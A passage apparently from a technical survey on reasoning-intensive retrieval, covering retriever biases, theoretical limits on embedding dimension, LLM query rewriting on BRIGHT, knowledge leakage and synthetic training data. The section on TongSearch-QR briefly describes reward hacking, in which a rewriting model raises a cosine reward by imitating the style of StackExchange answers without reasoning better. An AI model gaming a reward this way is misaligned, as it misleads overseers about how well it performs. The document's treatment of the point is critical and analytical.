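A model can do very well on such pairs by recognising topics. Suppose a training batch has 128 questions about unrelated things. The model gives each question's relevant passage a similarity of 0.8 and the other 127 passages 0.1. With a temperature of 0.05, the InfoNCE loss is

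$$-\log\frac{e^{16}}{e^{16}+127\,e^{2}}\approx 0.0001$$

The model has almost nothing left to learn from this batch. Hard negatives make the task harder, but they train the model to distinguish between passages on the same topic. If every relevant passage in the training data is also on the query's topic, the model sees no examples showing that a passage about salt can be better than one about boiling seawater.

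Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured what several embedding models respond to. They took Wikipedia articles with labelled facts and wrote 250 simple questions, such as what the sister city of Leonessa is. For each experiment they built two versions of a document that differed in one respect and compared their scores:

- **Literal matches.** A document that spelled a name exactly as the query did scored higher than one that used a longer form of the name.
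- **Length.** The sentence containing the answer scored higher alone than when the rest of the article followed it.
- **Position.** The score fell when they moved that sentence away from the start of the document.
- **Repetition.** Sentences that repeated the name in the query raised the score even though they didn't contain the answer.

These effects were consistent. For Dragon+, the best retriever in the original ImpliRet tests, comparing short and long names gave a paired t-statistic of 16.6, above the 1.97 threshold for significance. Across the 250 pairs, the average difference in score was slightly more than one standard deviation of the differences.

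Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases in pairs of documents. One document contained the name from the query twice, followed by a sentence that included the name but not the answer. The other contained the answer between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. Dragon+ scored the document with the answer higher in only 1.2% of cases. ReasonIR, a model trained for reasoning-intensive queries, did so in 8.0%, and ColBERT v2, a late-interaction model, in 7.6%.

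This test exaggerates the problem, because most of the second document is about something else and a single vector has to represent the whole text. The experiments on individual biases are more informative. None of the questions required inference, so the biases aren't failures of reasoning. But they disadvantage passages linked to the query only by inference, because those passages are less likely to repeat the query's words. BRIGHT's corpora also contain thousands of very short fragments. For the question about insects and lamps, a stray heading such as "Attracted to light" could benefit from both its wording and its length, while the page on proximate and ultimate causes would benefit from neither.

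Some evidence suggests that these tendencies come from training. Fayyaz and colleagues compared scores for documents with and without the answer. On average, Contriever, which learns without labelled queries, scored the documents without the answer higher. The tendency to score documents with the answer higher was clearest in the two Dragon models, which also had the best results on real Google queries. Fayyaz and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that the bias towards the start of a document emerges in contrastive pre-training and gets worse with training on MS MARCO.

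The training objective matters as well as the training pairs. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* describes a method that samples vectors close to the ones a model produces and rewards those that lead to better rankings. This method gave BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding a higher average on BRIGHT than further training with InfoNCE did. Changing the pairs or the objective doesn't require a different architecture.

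### One pass, before any passage is available

A person can reason through the seawater question in as many steps as it takes. An embedding model passes the query once through a fixed number of layers and outputs a vector. That single pass may be enough if the model has learned a strong association between drinking seawater and salt, but it may not be if the link takes several steps that didn't appear together in the training data.

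Wang and colleagues, who built the retriever CRE-T1, describe contrastive training as static because it fixes what counts as relevant in the geometry of the vectors, and the model can't adjust this for each new query. CRE-T1 instead generates short reasoning for each query, followed by a special token whose internal representation becomes the query vector. It still encodes each passage in one pass, so indexing a large corpus remains practical.

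The 4-billion-parameter version of CRE-T1 scored 37.1 on BRIGHT with the original queries. The three one-pass models, ReasonIR, RaDeR and Seed1.5-Embedding, scored between 24.4 and 27.2, although ReasonIR and RaDeR are larger. On LeetCode, however, CRE-T1 scored 14.9, against 35.0 for ReasonIR and 43.2 for Seed1.5-Embedding. Extra computation doesn't help with every kind of query, and it may hurt when the full statement of a problem contains clues that the reasoning leaves out.

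The comparison also changes several things at once, because CRE-T1 has a different base model and training data, and its developers used reinforcement learning. A cleaner test is to leave an embedding model unchanged and add a language model's reasoning to its queries. This raises most models' scores on BRIGHT, which shows that the query vector can improve without changing the encoder. But the language model also contributes its own knowledge, so the gain could come from that knowledge as much as from the extra reasoning steps.

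I think "static" is somewhat misleading as a diagnosis.

 

A fixed function can still map the seawater question to a vector that strongly represents salt, and training could produce such a function. The constraint is how much an encoder can infer in one pass, which nobody has measured directly on BRIGHT.

Passage encoders have a similar limit. In the handbag example, the encoder could in principle infer the unstated price and include it in the vector, but the chat may support dozens of other conclusions, and a single vector has to leave most of them out.

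### Missing knowledge

An encoder can encode salt in the query vector only if its training connected salt with drinking seawater. Such knowledge matters for BRIGHT's theorem statements, where models built on large language models score several times as high as BM25. It matters less for the handbags, since the passage contains everything needed.

To check whether exposure to BRIGHT's text inflates scores, Su and colleagues trained GritLM further on StackExchange text from the benchmark's own corpora and on pairs of questions and answers. They didn't show it which passages were relevant to which queries. If the model had mainly lacked domain knowledge, this training should have helped.

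| Dataset | GritLM | After further training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 25.0 | 21.1 | −3.9 |
| Earth Science | 32.8 | 25.5 | −7.3 |
| Economics | 19.0 | 18.8 | −0.2 |
| Psychology | 19.9 | 30.7 | +10.8 |
| Robotics | 17.3 | 12.7 | −4.6 |
| Stack Overflow | 11.6 | 12.1 | +0.5 |
| Sustainable Living | 18.0 | 21.9 | +3.9 |
| Average | 20.5 | 20.4 | −0.1 |

Su and colleagues conclude from the average score that the benchmark is robust to this kind of exposure and that retrieval needs reasoning, not just knowledge of the domain. The scores on individual datasets make this less clear. With about 100 queries per dataset, changes of 4 points could be noise, but the changes of 10.8 points in Psychology and 7.3 in Earth Science probably aren't. The training seems to have changed the model considerably, with gains and losses that happened to cancel out in the average.

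GritLM may have gained useful knowledge of psychology while the extra training damaged its ability to retrieve in other fields. Or the question-and-answer pairs may have taught it a notion of relevance that suits Psychology. A single training run can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that training on the relevant text isn't enough to improve retrieval reliably. This fits R2MED's finding that medical embedding models had no clear advantage on medical queries.

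An embedding can also omit a fact that the underlying language model has learned. The language model may readily complete "seawater is unsafe to drink because of its" with "salt", but the query's vector will reflect this only if training has rewarded the model for including it.

### Too few dimensions

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proposed a more fundamental limit. Vectors of a fixed length can't represent every possible combination of relevant passages, however well the embedding model is trained.

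In the simplest case, embeddings have one dimension and three passages sit at −1, 0 and 1. A query is also a single number, and a passage's score is its position multiplied by the query. The top two passages are 1 and 0 for a positive query and −1 and 0 for a negative one, so no query returns the two outer passages without the middle one. In two dimensions the problem disappears, because the passages can form a triangle and a query can point towards any of its sides.

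The general argument uses sign rank, a concept from communication complexity:

1. Make a table with a row for each query and a column for each passage. Write +1 where the passage is relevant and −1 where it isn't. Call this table $M$.
2. Make a second table, $B$, of the model's scores. If the vectors have $d$ numbers, every score is a sum of $d$ products, so the rank of $B$ is at most $d$.
3. If the model ranks every relevant passage above every irrelevant one, each row has a cutoff between the two groups. Subtract each row's cutoff from its scores. The signs now match $M$, and the subtraction has raised the rank by at most 1.
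4. The sign rank of $M$ is the lowest rank of any table with the same signs. It follows that

$$d\ge \operatorname{rank}_{\pm}(M)-1$$

The sign rank of a table can be arbitrarily high, so for any number of dimensions, there is some pattern of relevance that no embedding model with that many dimensions can reproduce.

### Why the bound is weaker than it looks

The argument is correct, but it has little force when each query has only a few relevant passages. Number the passages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give passage $t$ the vector $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. To retrieve passages $a$ and $b$, use the score

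$$-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

This is zero for $a$ and $b$ and negative for every other passage. Expanding it gives a weighted sum of $t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and $t^4$, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, so the four weights can serve as the query vector. Four dimensions are therefore enough to retrieve any pair from a corpus of any size, and $2k$ dimensions are enough for sets of $k$ passages.

Several replies to Weller and colleagues rely on this fact. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that dimension alone can't explain the failures Weller and colleagues observed. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the minimum dimension grows with the number of passages to retrieve, not with the size of the corpus. Weller and colleagues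 now acknowledge the point. The current version of their paper moves the sign-rank proof to an appendix and relies on a bound that also requires a gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant passages.

The gap, or margin, matters because the polynomial trick needs extreme precision. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) can guarantee a margin of only about $(2n)^{-2k}$ for a construction with $2k+1$ dimensions and vectors of length 1. With $n = 50{,}000$ passages and $k = 2$ relevant ones per query, that is around $10^{-20}$, far too small for the precision at which computers normally store embeddings.

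If the margin $m$ has to be usable, the bound for retrieving every possible set of $k$ passages from $n$ is

$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/m)}$$

The largest possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, or 0.35 for pairs ($k = 2$). At that margin, the formula requires only 16 dimensions for every pair from 50,000 passages. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions actually needed for the best margin is proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. This number grows slowly with the corpus size $n$, and current models have between several hundred and a few thousand dimensions.

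Weller and colleagues also tested the limit experimentally by optimising the vectors directly, without any text, and adding passages until they could no longer retrieve every pair. With 12 dimensions, they could retrieve every pair from up to about 46 passages. By extrapolation, they estimated a limit of 4 million passages for 1,024 dimensions. These limits depend partly on the training method. Bangachev and colleagues needed far fewer dimensions when they replaced InfoNCE with a sigmoid loss.

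### LIMIT: easy questions with difficult combinations

Weller and colleagues built a dataset named LIMIT to test whether real models have trouble. Each document lists things that a fictional person likes, and each query asks who likes one of them, such as quokkas. Each of the 1,000 queries has exactly two relevant documents. These all come from the same group of 46 documents, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The full corpus has 50,000 documents, and a small version has only those 46.

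| Retriever | Full version, recall in first 100 | Small version, recall in first 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 |

The embedding models did very badly on LIMIT, even though it requires no inference. The document that answers "who likes quokkas" says that someone likes quokkas. The low scores show that embedding models can lose individual details when a document contains dozens of unrelated ones. BM25 solves almost all of LIMIT but scores 14.5 on BRIGHT, so a low score on LIMIT doesn't explain a low score on BRIGHT.

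BM25's advantage also depends on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3-Embedding's by 38.9%. BM25 then scored lower than most of the embedding models.

Embedding dimension probably doesn't explain even the low scores on LIMIT. Truncating the vectors lowers scores, but it also discards information that the model learned to store in the removed dimensions. Twelve dimensions should be enough for the small version of LIMIT. Promptriever and Qwen3-Embedding both have 4,096, yet Promptriever found nearly three times as many of the relevant documents in that version.

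Some relevance patterns require impractically long vectors. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed a family of these patterns for which single vectors need exponential size, while models with several vectors per text need only polynomial size. But $2k$ dimensions are enough to rank $k$ relevant documents first, so the queries in such a family must each have an enormous number of relevant documents, whereas BRIGHT's queries average between about 2 and 20.

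### How well BRIGHT's passages could be ranked

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested the dimension explanation on BRIGHT. They kept the passage vectors fixed and used the labels to search for the best possible vector for each query, ignoring the query's text. They then measured recall in the top k results, where k is the number of gold passages for the query.

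These ideal query vectors achieved an average recall of 98% on the 12 datasets for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and about 98% for DistilBERT, a much smaller model with 768 dimensions. Recall was lowest on Stack Overflow, probably because so many of its passages are duplicates. If only one of two identical passages has a gold label, no query vector can separate them.

So the vectors have enough dimensions for BRIGHT. But random vectors would do nearly as well on this test, so it doesn't show that the embeddings capture the right relationships. Suppose each passage has a random vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, and the query vector is the sum of the vectors of five gold passages. Each gold passage scores about 1, mostly from the product of its vector with itself. The other passages score around 0, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5/768}=0.08$. Even among 400,000 passages, the highest of these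 scores would be only about 0.4. A suitable query vector almost always exists, but it is hard to compute from the words of the query.

The real query encoder of Qwen3-Embedding-4B had an average recall of only 10%. Wikum and colleagues then trained it on 70% of the BRIGHT queries and their gold passages. Recall rose to 98% on those queries but to only 25% on the held-out queries, because the encoder had largely memorised the training queries.

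Much of the improvement on held-out queries came from Pony, whose tasks share many gold passages. Recall on Pony rose from under 1% to 79%. Without Pony, average recall rose from 11% to 20%, which is still a substantial gain with only 53 to 135 training queries per dataset. An encoder might well learn something more general from a larger and more varied training set.

### What retraining rules out

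Embedding models with the same architecture score higher on BRIGHT after training on queries that need inference. Retraining adds no dimensions and the model still encodes each query in one pass, so neither limit can explain the part of the gap that retraining closes. This result and the 98% recall of the ideal query vectors make a shortage of dimensions a poor explanation for low scores on BRIGHT.

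The training explanation fits best, since training is what changed. It also fits the GritLM result, because training on more text didn't reward the model for connecting a query with a passage on another topic. Missing knowledge could still be part of the cause. New training pairs contain both facts and examples of relevance, so a higher score after retraining doesn't show which of them helped.

Better training pairs may not be enough for every task. Wikum and colleagues constructed a task for which a small network could encode every query perfectly, but training is extremely unlikely to find that network. The relevant passages depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing one keyword can change the whole set of relevant passages, and averages over the training data contain almost no information about the rule. Under some conditions, the usual training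 by gradient descent learns only from such averages. For any method that does, the number of averages it needs grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary.

Real queries are less contrived than this, and a method that examines individual examples can solve the constructed task quickly. But the potter's problem is difficult in a similar, milder way, because a single sentence determines which theorem is relevant.

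Encoding the query in a single pass may account for some of the gap that remains after retraining. ReasonIR, an encoder trained for this task, scores 24.4 on the original queries and 29.9 when GPT-4 writes out the reasoning first, so GPT-4 adds something the encoder misses. The comparison can't show whether the encoder lacked the reasoning steps or the knowledge, because GPT-4 provides both.

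## Writing out the reasoning before the search

A language model can supply the inference that an embedding model misses. For example, it can generate the explanation that boiled seawater is unsafe because of its salt, and the retriever then searches with text that mentions salt. In the three-dimensional example, mentioning salt in the query was enough to rank the right passage first. Rewriting the query leaves the passages and their vectors unchanged, so it works with BM25 and any embedding model.

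### Searching with an invented answer

Most current methods derive from HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), which Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. HyDE asks a language model to write a passage that answers the query, embeds this passage, and searches for real passages whose embeddings are close to it. An encoder can learn to compare passages with each other from unlabelled text, whereas learning to match questions with the passages that answer them usually requires labelled pairs.

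The language model writes $N$ passages $\hat d_1,\dots,\hat d_N$, and the encoder $f$ turns each into a vector. The query vector is the average of these and the vector of the original query:

$$\hat v_q=\frac{1}{N+1}\left[f(q)+\sum_{k=1}^{N}f(\hat d_k)\right]$$

Invented passages can contain mistakes. Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to filter many of them out, because a vector can't hold every detail. If a draft gives the wrong figure for the salt content of the sea, its vector should still lie near passages about salt in seawater. This loss of detail makes it hard for an embedding model to pick the most useful of several passages on one topic, but it helps here, unless the draft is about the wrong concept.

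On DL19, a set of ordinary web searches, HyDE raised Contriever's nDCG@10 from 44.5 to 61.3 using passages written by OpenAI's InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues also tested a version of Contriever trained on labelled web searches, which scored 62.1 on its own. InstructGPT's passages raised that score to 67.4, but passages from Flan-T5, a much smaller model, lowered it to 60.2.

### BRIGHT with a language model's reasoning

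Su and colleagues prompt a language model to identify the essential problem in the post, reason step by step about what a relevant document should include, and draft an answer. The resulting text replaces the original query.

For the question about insects and LED lamps, a good response might start with the problem, which is whether a lamp without heat rules out an evolved link between light and heat. It might then describe a useful document as one that separates the trigger of a behaviour from the reason it evolved. The draft answer could be that LEDs rule out heat only as the proximate cause, while the asker is proposing an ultimate cause. This adds the words "proximate" and "ultimate" to the query. If "proximate" occurred in 57 of the 57,359 Biology passages, BM25 would give it a rarity weight of 6.9, and the page on causation would be easy to find.

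The table gives average nDCG@10 for three retrievers with the original queries and with reasoning from two language models, GPT-4 and the much smaller GritLM.

| Retriever | Reasoning from | StackExchange | Coding | Theorems | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 17.2 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 14.5 |
| BM25 | GritLM | 25.0 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 19.4 |
| BM25 | GPT-4 | 34.8 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 27.0 |
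| Instructor-XL | none | 23.5 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| Instructor-XL | GritLM | 30.1 | 13.1 | 10.5 | 22.4 |
| Instructor-XL | GPT-4 | 35.2 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 26.9 |
| gte-Qwen1.5 | none | 22.8 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| gte-Qwen1.5 | GritLM | 23.5 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 19.9 |
| gte-Qwen1.5 | GPT-4 | 28.5 | 15.3 | 22.6 | 24.8 |

BM25, a word-counting formula from the 1990s, beat every embedding model in the test when the searches used GPT-4's reasoning. gte-Qwen1.5, the best retriever on the original queries, gained only 2.3 points from the reasoning. Su and colleagues suggest that BM25 can adapt to different queries, whereas text written by a language model is unlike anything in the embedding models' training data.

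A plausible explanation is that the two methods handle unhelpful words differently. In BM25, a query word that matches nothing adds nothing to a document's score, so a long draft does little harm as long as it contains a few of the right terms. An embedding model has to fit the whole draft into one vector, including the parts that don't help. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* reports that GPT-4's rewritten queries average 656 tokens in Biology, compared with 115 for the original posts.

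But unfamiliar text can't be the main reason gte-Qwen1.5 gained so little. Instructor-XL and BGE-large are also trained embedding models, and they gained 8.0 and 8.3 points. GritLM's reasoning also raised gte-Qwen1.5's score slightly on StackExchange but lowered it by 10 points on the theorem datasets, and GritLM's drafts should be about equally unfamiliar in both places. It seems more likely that GritLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, often got the mathematics wrong, and that its drafts replaced queries that gte-Qwen1.5 had handled fairly well.

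A strong embedding model may also have less to gain because it already captures some of the connections. On the theorem statements, GPT-4's reasoning raised BM25 from 4.9 to 20.8 but gte-Qwen1.5 only from 32.9 to 34.6. This can't be the whole explanation either, since E5-Mistral went from 26.8 to 36.6 on the same dataset. ReasonIR, which starts higher than gte-Qwen1.5, gains 5.5 points from GPT-4's reasoning. Its developers trained it on generated queries that need inference, so familiarity probably matters to some extent. A cleaner test would change only the length and style of GPT-4's reasoning.

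### Instructions that fit the corpus

Reasoning doesn't help on every dataset. With GPT-4's text, BM25's score fell from 24.4 to 19.3 on LeetCode and from 6.2 to 3.9 on AoPS. In both datasets, the gold passages are other problems solved by the same method, and a drafted answer to one problem may not look much like another problem.

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SkillQR*, tested whether a better instruction could fix this. They had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the queries, then searched with ReasonIR. A general instruction to write relevant and helpful information raised the average from 24.4 to 30.4. Instructions tailored to each coding and theorem dataset raised it further, to 33.0. The instruction for Pony, for example, asks for the relevant syntax and language features and an explanation of how to use them.

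| Dataset | Original query | General instruction | Tailored instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 35.0 | 31.7 | 37.2 |
| Pony | 10.4 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| AoPS | 14.9 | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| Theorem statements | 26.7 | 37.5 | 45.0 |

The tailored instructions specified what kind of passage to imitate, but the rewriting model was the same in both cases, with no more knowledge or reasoning ability. On Pony, these instructions nearly doubled the score, which suggests that much of the benefit there comes from knowing that the corpus is a language manual. People searching a real manual would know that too, but they might not know what form a useful page takes when searching the web.

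Writing such instructions by hand takes time and familiarity with the corpus. SkillQR automates this by grouping the passages by their vectors, having a language model read samples from each group, and writing up to five instructions. The rewriting model then picks one for each query. AoPS remains difficult even with instructions written by people, perhaps because a competition problem often has several solutions, and the drafted solution may not use the technique on which the label is based.

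### Training a small model to rewrite

GPT-4 is expensive to call for every search, and some organisations can't send their queries to an outside service. In *TongSearch-QR*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters to rewrite queries.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a rewritten query $q'$ is how much closer it lies than the original query $q$ to a set of target texts $D^+$:

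$$R(q,q')=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{d\in D^+}\left[\cos(q',d)-\cos(q,d)\right]$$

The cosines come from bge-base, a small embedding model. The targets are answers to StackExchange questions, some selected by the askers and the others written by reasoning models.

For each question the model writes 16 versions, and the algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for that question. If there were only three versions, with rewards of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the average would be 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.041, so the versions would score about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training would make the third version more likely and the first less likely, even though the first improved on the original query.

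This reward takes little compute because it doesn't require searching a corpus. Qin and colleagues describe it as immune to reward hacking, meaning that a model can't earn a high reward without doing the task. That seems too strong, because the reward measures resemblance to an answer, and a model could increase it by picking up the tone and vocabulary of StackExchange answers without reasoning any better.

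Still, the training transferred to BRIGHT. With BM25, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27.9, which was above GPT-4o's 26.5 but below the 30.2 of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 24.6. With ReasonIR as the retriever, the larger model scored 31.9, two points more than GPT-4.

The reward also works well with messy data. When Qin and colleagues trained the small model to reproduce the selected answers word for word, it scored 12.8, lower than BM25 with no rewriting. With reinforcement learning on the same answers, it scored 24.6. People's answers contain picture links and other clutter, and a model trained to copy them learns to produce that clutter too. The cosine is less sensitive to such noise.

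### Showing the model what the search found

*ThinkQE* (Lei, Shen and Yates, 2025) requires no training. BM25 first retrieves five passages for the original query. ThinkQE gives these to a reasoning model, warns it that most are wrong, and asks it to write a correct passage from its own knowledge. It adds the new text to the query and repeats the process, for three rounds in total. It also repeats the original query until those words make up a quarter of the final query, so that the added text doesn't outweigh them too heavily.

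On the seven StackExchange datasets, BM25 scored 17.0 with the original queries. HyDE-style drafts from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model raised this to 27.2. ThinkQE reached 34.9 with the same model and 36.0, its best score, with Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. Even poor search results can show the model which words the corpus uses. Lei and colleagues left out the coding and mathematics datasets because they doubted that prose expansions would suit those datasets.

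They also had the model write the passage without thinking first, and the score fell from 32.5 to 29.8. Qin and colleagues found the opposite with their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 22.7 without separate thinking and 20.9 with it. A model that small may not reason well enough for the extra steps to help.

These rewriters seem to help less with retrievers that already do well on BRIGHT. Jiang and colleagues compared them on two embedding models trained for reasoning-intensive retrieval. For this comparison, ThinkQE used search results from the embedding model being tested instead of BM25.

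| Rewriter | Diver | ReasonEmbed | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 36.2 | 0 |
| TongSearch-QR, 7B | 32.6 | 38.1 | 17.7 |
| Reasoner-Rewriter, 7B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 21.1 |
| SkillQR, 7B | 34.7 | 38.3 | 13.9 |
| ThinkQE, 14B | 34.1 | 39.3 | 85.3 |

The gains are between 0.7 and 3.1 points, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between SkillQR and the other methods of its size. Reasoner-Rewriter's score is hard to generalise from because its developers made its 68,000 training samples from BRIGHT's documents. The times are for one H100, a high-end data-centre chip. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* reports that a BM25 search takes about 0.06 seconds, so the rewriting takes hundreds of times as long as the search.

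### Condensing the query instead

INF-X-Retriever, which the developer INF released in December 2025, shortens the query to its core intent instead of drafting an answer, then searches once without a reranker. INF reports an average of 63.4 on BRIGHT, compared with 46.8 for the next-best system in its comparison.

INF makes two criticisms of hypothetical answers. The first is that retrieval is redundant if the language model can already answer the question. But people may also want a source they can check, and knowing a principle doesn't give them one. A lawyer may know that long use of a path can create a right and still need the case that supports it. The second criticism is that if the model can't answer the question, the answer it invents can lead the search to misleading passages. This is reasonable, and HyDE's results with Flan-T5 support it.

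The system has two parts, a query aligner and an embedding model. The query aligner is Qwen2.5-7B, trained further with reinforcement learning. INF (2025) reports prompting it to write a concise search query of under 200 words that captures the core intent and ignores any instructions meant for a language model, and using the same prompt for every dataset. INF made the embedding model, inf-retriever-v1-pro, by training an earlier retriever further.

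The aligner seems to account for more than half of the score. When Zhao and colleagues tested the embedding model by itself, it scored 26.3 on BRIGHT, 37 points below the full system. On the whole-page version of BRIGHT, INF itself reports 54.6 for the full system and 30.5 for the embedding model alone. By comparison, GPT-4's full written reasoning added 12.5 points to BM25's score and 5.5 to ReasonIR's.

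Condensing alone seems unlikely to do this. Removing clutter should help with the long Robotics posts and their pasted code, but the query about boiled seawater has no clutter to remove, and a shorter version still wouldn't mention salt. AoPS is the most puzzling case because its problems average only 117 tokens, and the relevant passages share a technique that the problem doesn't name. INF-X-Retriever scores 51.9 there, while no other system in INF's comparison scores above 17.2. Either the aligner has learned to add the missing concept, which goes beyond extracting intent, or something else in its training suits this benchmark.

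INF has released both models, but their model cards don't describe the training data for either one or the reward used to train the aligner. The data matters because training on BRIGHT's own queries can produce very high scores that don't carry over to new queries, as Wikum and colleagues found when they trained a query encoder this way. Nothing published shows that INF did this, but without a description of the training data or a test on new queries, the score of 63.4 is weak evidence that condensing works better than reasoning.

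### Whether rewriting tests memory

A language model that writes a good draft may have memorized the answer, since its training data could include the cited page, the StackExchange post or the answer below it. If so, the retriever only has to match the draft with a near copy, which is much easier than finding a passage whose relevance has to be inferred.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, looked for this in fact checking, where the task is to find evidence for or against a claim. Seven language models wrote passages about each claim, and GPT-4o-mini checked whether the gold evidence implied any sentence in them. Between 28% and 84% of claims had such a sentence, depending on the model, method and dataset.

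BM25 scored an nDCG@5 of 45.5 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, when it searched with the claims alone. With drafts added, it scored 57.1 on the claims whose drafts matched the evidence and 37.6 on the others. Yoon and colleagues conclude that leaked knowledge may be inflating the benefits of these methods.

The comparison is flawed, though, because the 45.5 is an average over all claims, while the 37.6 covers only those for which the model failed to produce the evidence. These are probably the more obscure claims, and BM25 might have done badly on them without drafts. A matching sentence also doesn't prove that the model saw the benchmark's documents, since the same fact may appear in many places.

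In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) avoid the first problem. They asked a language model each question, split the questions by whether it answered correctly, and measured the original score for each group. The table shows nDCG@10 for BM25, with Llama 3 8B drafting a passage or paraphrasing the query.

| Questions | Model knows the answer | Original query | With drafted passage | With paraphrase |
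|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | 21.7 | +7.4 | +3.8 |
| Natural Questions | yes | 19.9 | +9.4 | +3.8 |
| MS MARCO | no | 27.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| MS MARCO | yes | 20.1 | +4.0 | +1.8 |

Drafts help more when the model knows the answer, which partly supports the objection. But on Natural Questions, they add 7.4 points even when it doesn't. A draft with the wrong answer can still be on the right topic and contain the right vocabulary. The evidence for INF's argument is also mixed. On questions the model couldn't answer, paraphrasing was safer than drafting on MS MARCO, but drafting gained about twice as much as paraphrasing on Natural Questions.

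These are ordinary searches, and BRIGHT may depend more on the knowledge of the model that writes the reasoning. Its StackExchange questions are public, and a model from 2024 answered them fairly well without retrieving anything. GPT-4's reasoning raised BM25 by 34.7 points in Biology but by only 5.3 in Robotics, where the answer often depends on the poster's own code. Qin and colleagues also suspect that Biology and Earth Science are unusually knowledge-intensive, because those were the only two datasets where training on answers from the very large DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better than training on a smaller model's answers.

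One reply is that knowledge is part of the inference. Connecting boiled seawater with a passage about salt requires knowing that salt doesn't evaporate, and a chemist who remembers this isn't cheating. The objection is much stronger when a model has memorised the particular page that someone cited, because memorising it won't help with documents the model has never seen.

Another response is to rely less on what the model makes up. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) replaces HyDE's invented passages with real ones, using a language model to judge which results of a first search are relevant, so the new query vector can't contain invented facts. This only works if the first search finds something relevant, and on BRIGHT it often doesn't. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (2026) keeps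 the generated text but tries to filter out the invented terms.

Abe and colleagues' split between questions the model could already answer and those it could not would also work on BRIGHT. If rewriting helped only with the first group, its gains on BRIGHT would be weak evidence that it helps with searches in unfamiliar material. A good result on the second group would be much better evidence that working out what a useful passage should contain helps to find it.

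## Training embedding models on queries that need inference

A rewriting model has to run for every search, and the rewriters compared above took between 14 and 85 seconds per query. Training an embedding model to make the inference itself takes a lot of computation once, but the trained model still encodes each query in a single pass. Training data is hard to find because few collections contain pairs of queries and passages linked only by inference, so developers mostly have language models generate them.

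### A document, a hard query and a misleading passage

In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained the first embedding model meant for reasoning tasks in general. They started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its attention lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so they changed it to run in both directions and let every token draw on the whole text. Wei and colleagues also regard one-directional attention as a weakness of retrievers built on language models, and suggest diffusion language models, whose attention already runs both ways, as an alternative.

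About 80% of ReasonIR's 1.73 million training samples are ordinary pairs from public datasets. Another 100,521 have what Shao and colleagues call hard queries, which they generated from documents. They took documents that Su and colleagues had collected for BRIGHT and discarded those that a classifier rated low on educational value. They then gave the remaining documents, one at a time, to a larger version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. They instructed it to identify the key concepts and typical problems of the field, then write a question set in a realistic scenario. The question had to make sense without the document and couldn't refer to it. Each document served as the relevant passage for its question.

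Suppose a document explains that salt stays behind when seawater boils. With no special instructions, a language model might write a query about what happens to the salt in seawater when it boils, and the shared words would be enough to find the passage. The ReasonIR instructions should produce a harder query, such as one from a sailor stranded on an island with a pot and firewood but no fresh water, who wants to know whether boiling the lagoon water for long enough will make it drinkable. But the instructions also call for technical terms from the document's field, which could reintroduce the concept that the harder query leaves out.

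Developers usually find hard negatives by running a retriever and taking highly ranked passages that have no relevance label. This works badly here because existing retrievers are poor at these queries, and because many passages can help with one question, so an unlabelled passage may well be useful. Shao and colleagues therefore had the language model write a hard negative too, in a separate step because negatives written together with the query came out short and easy. For the sailor's question, a good hard negative would explain how many minutes to boil lake water to kill bacteria.

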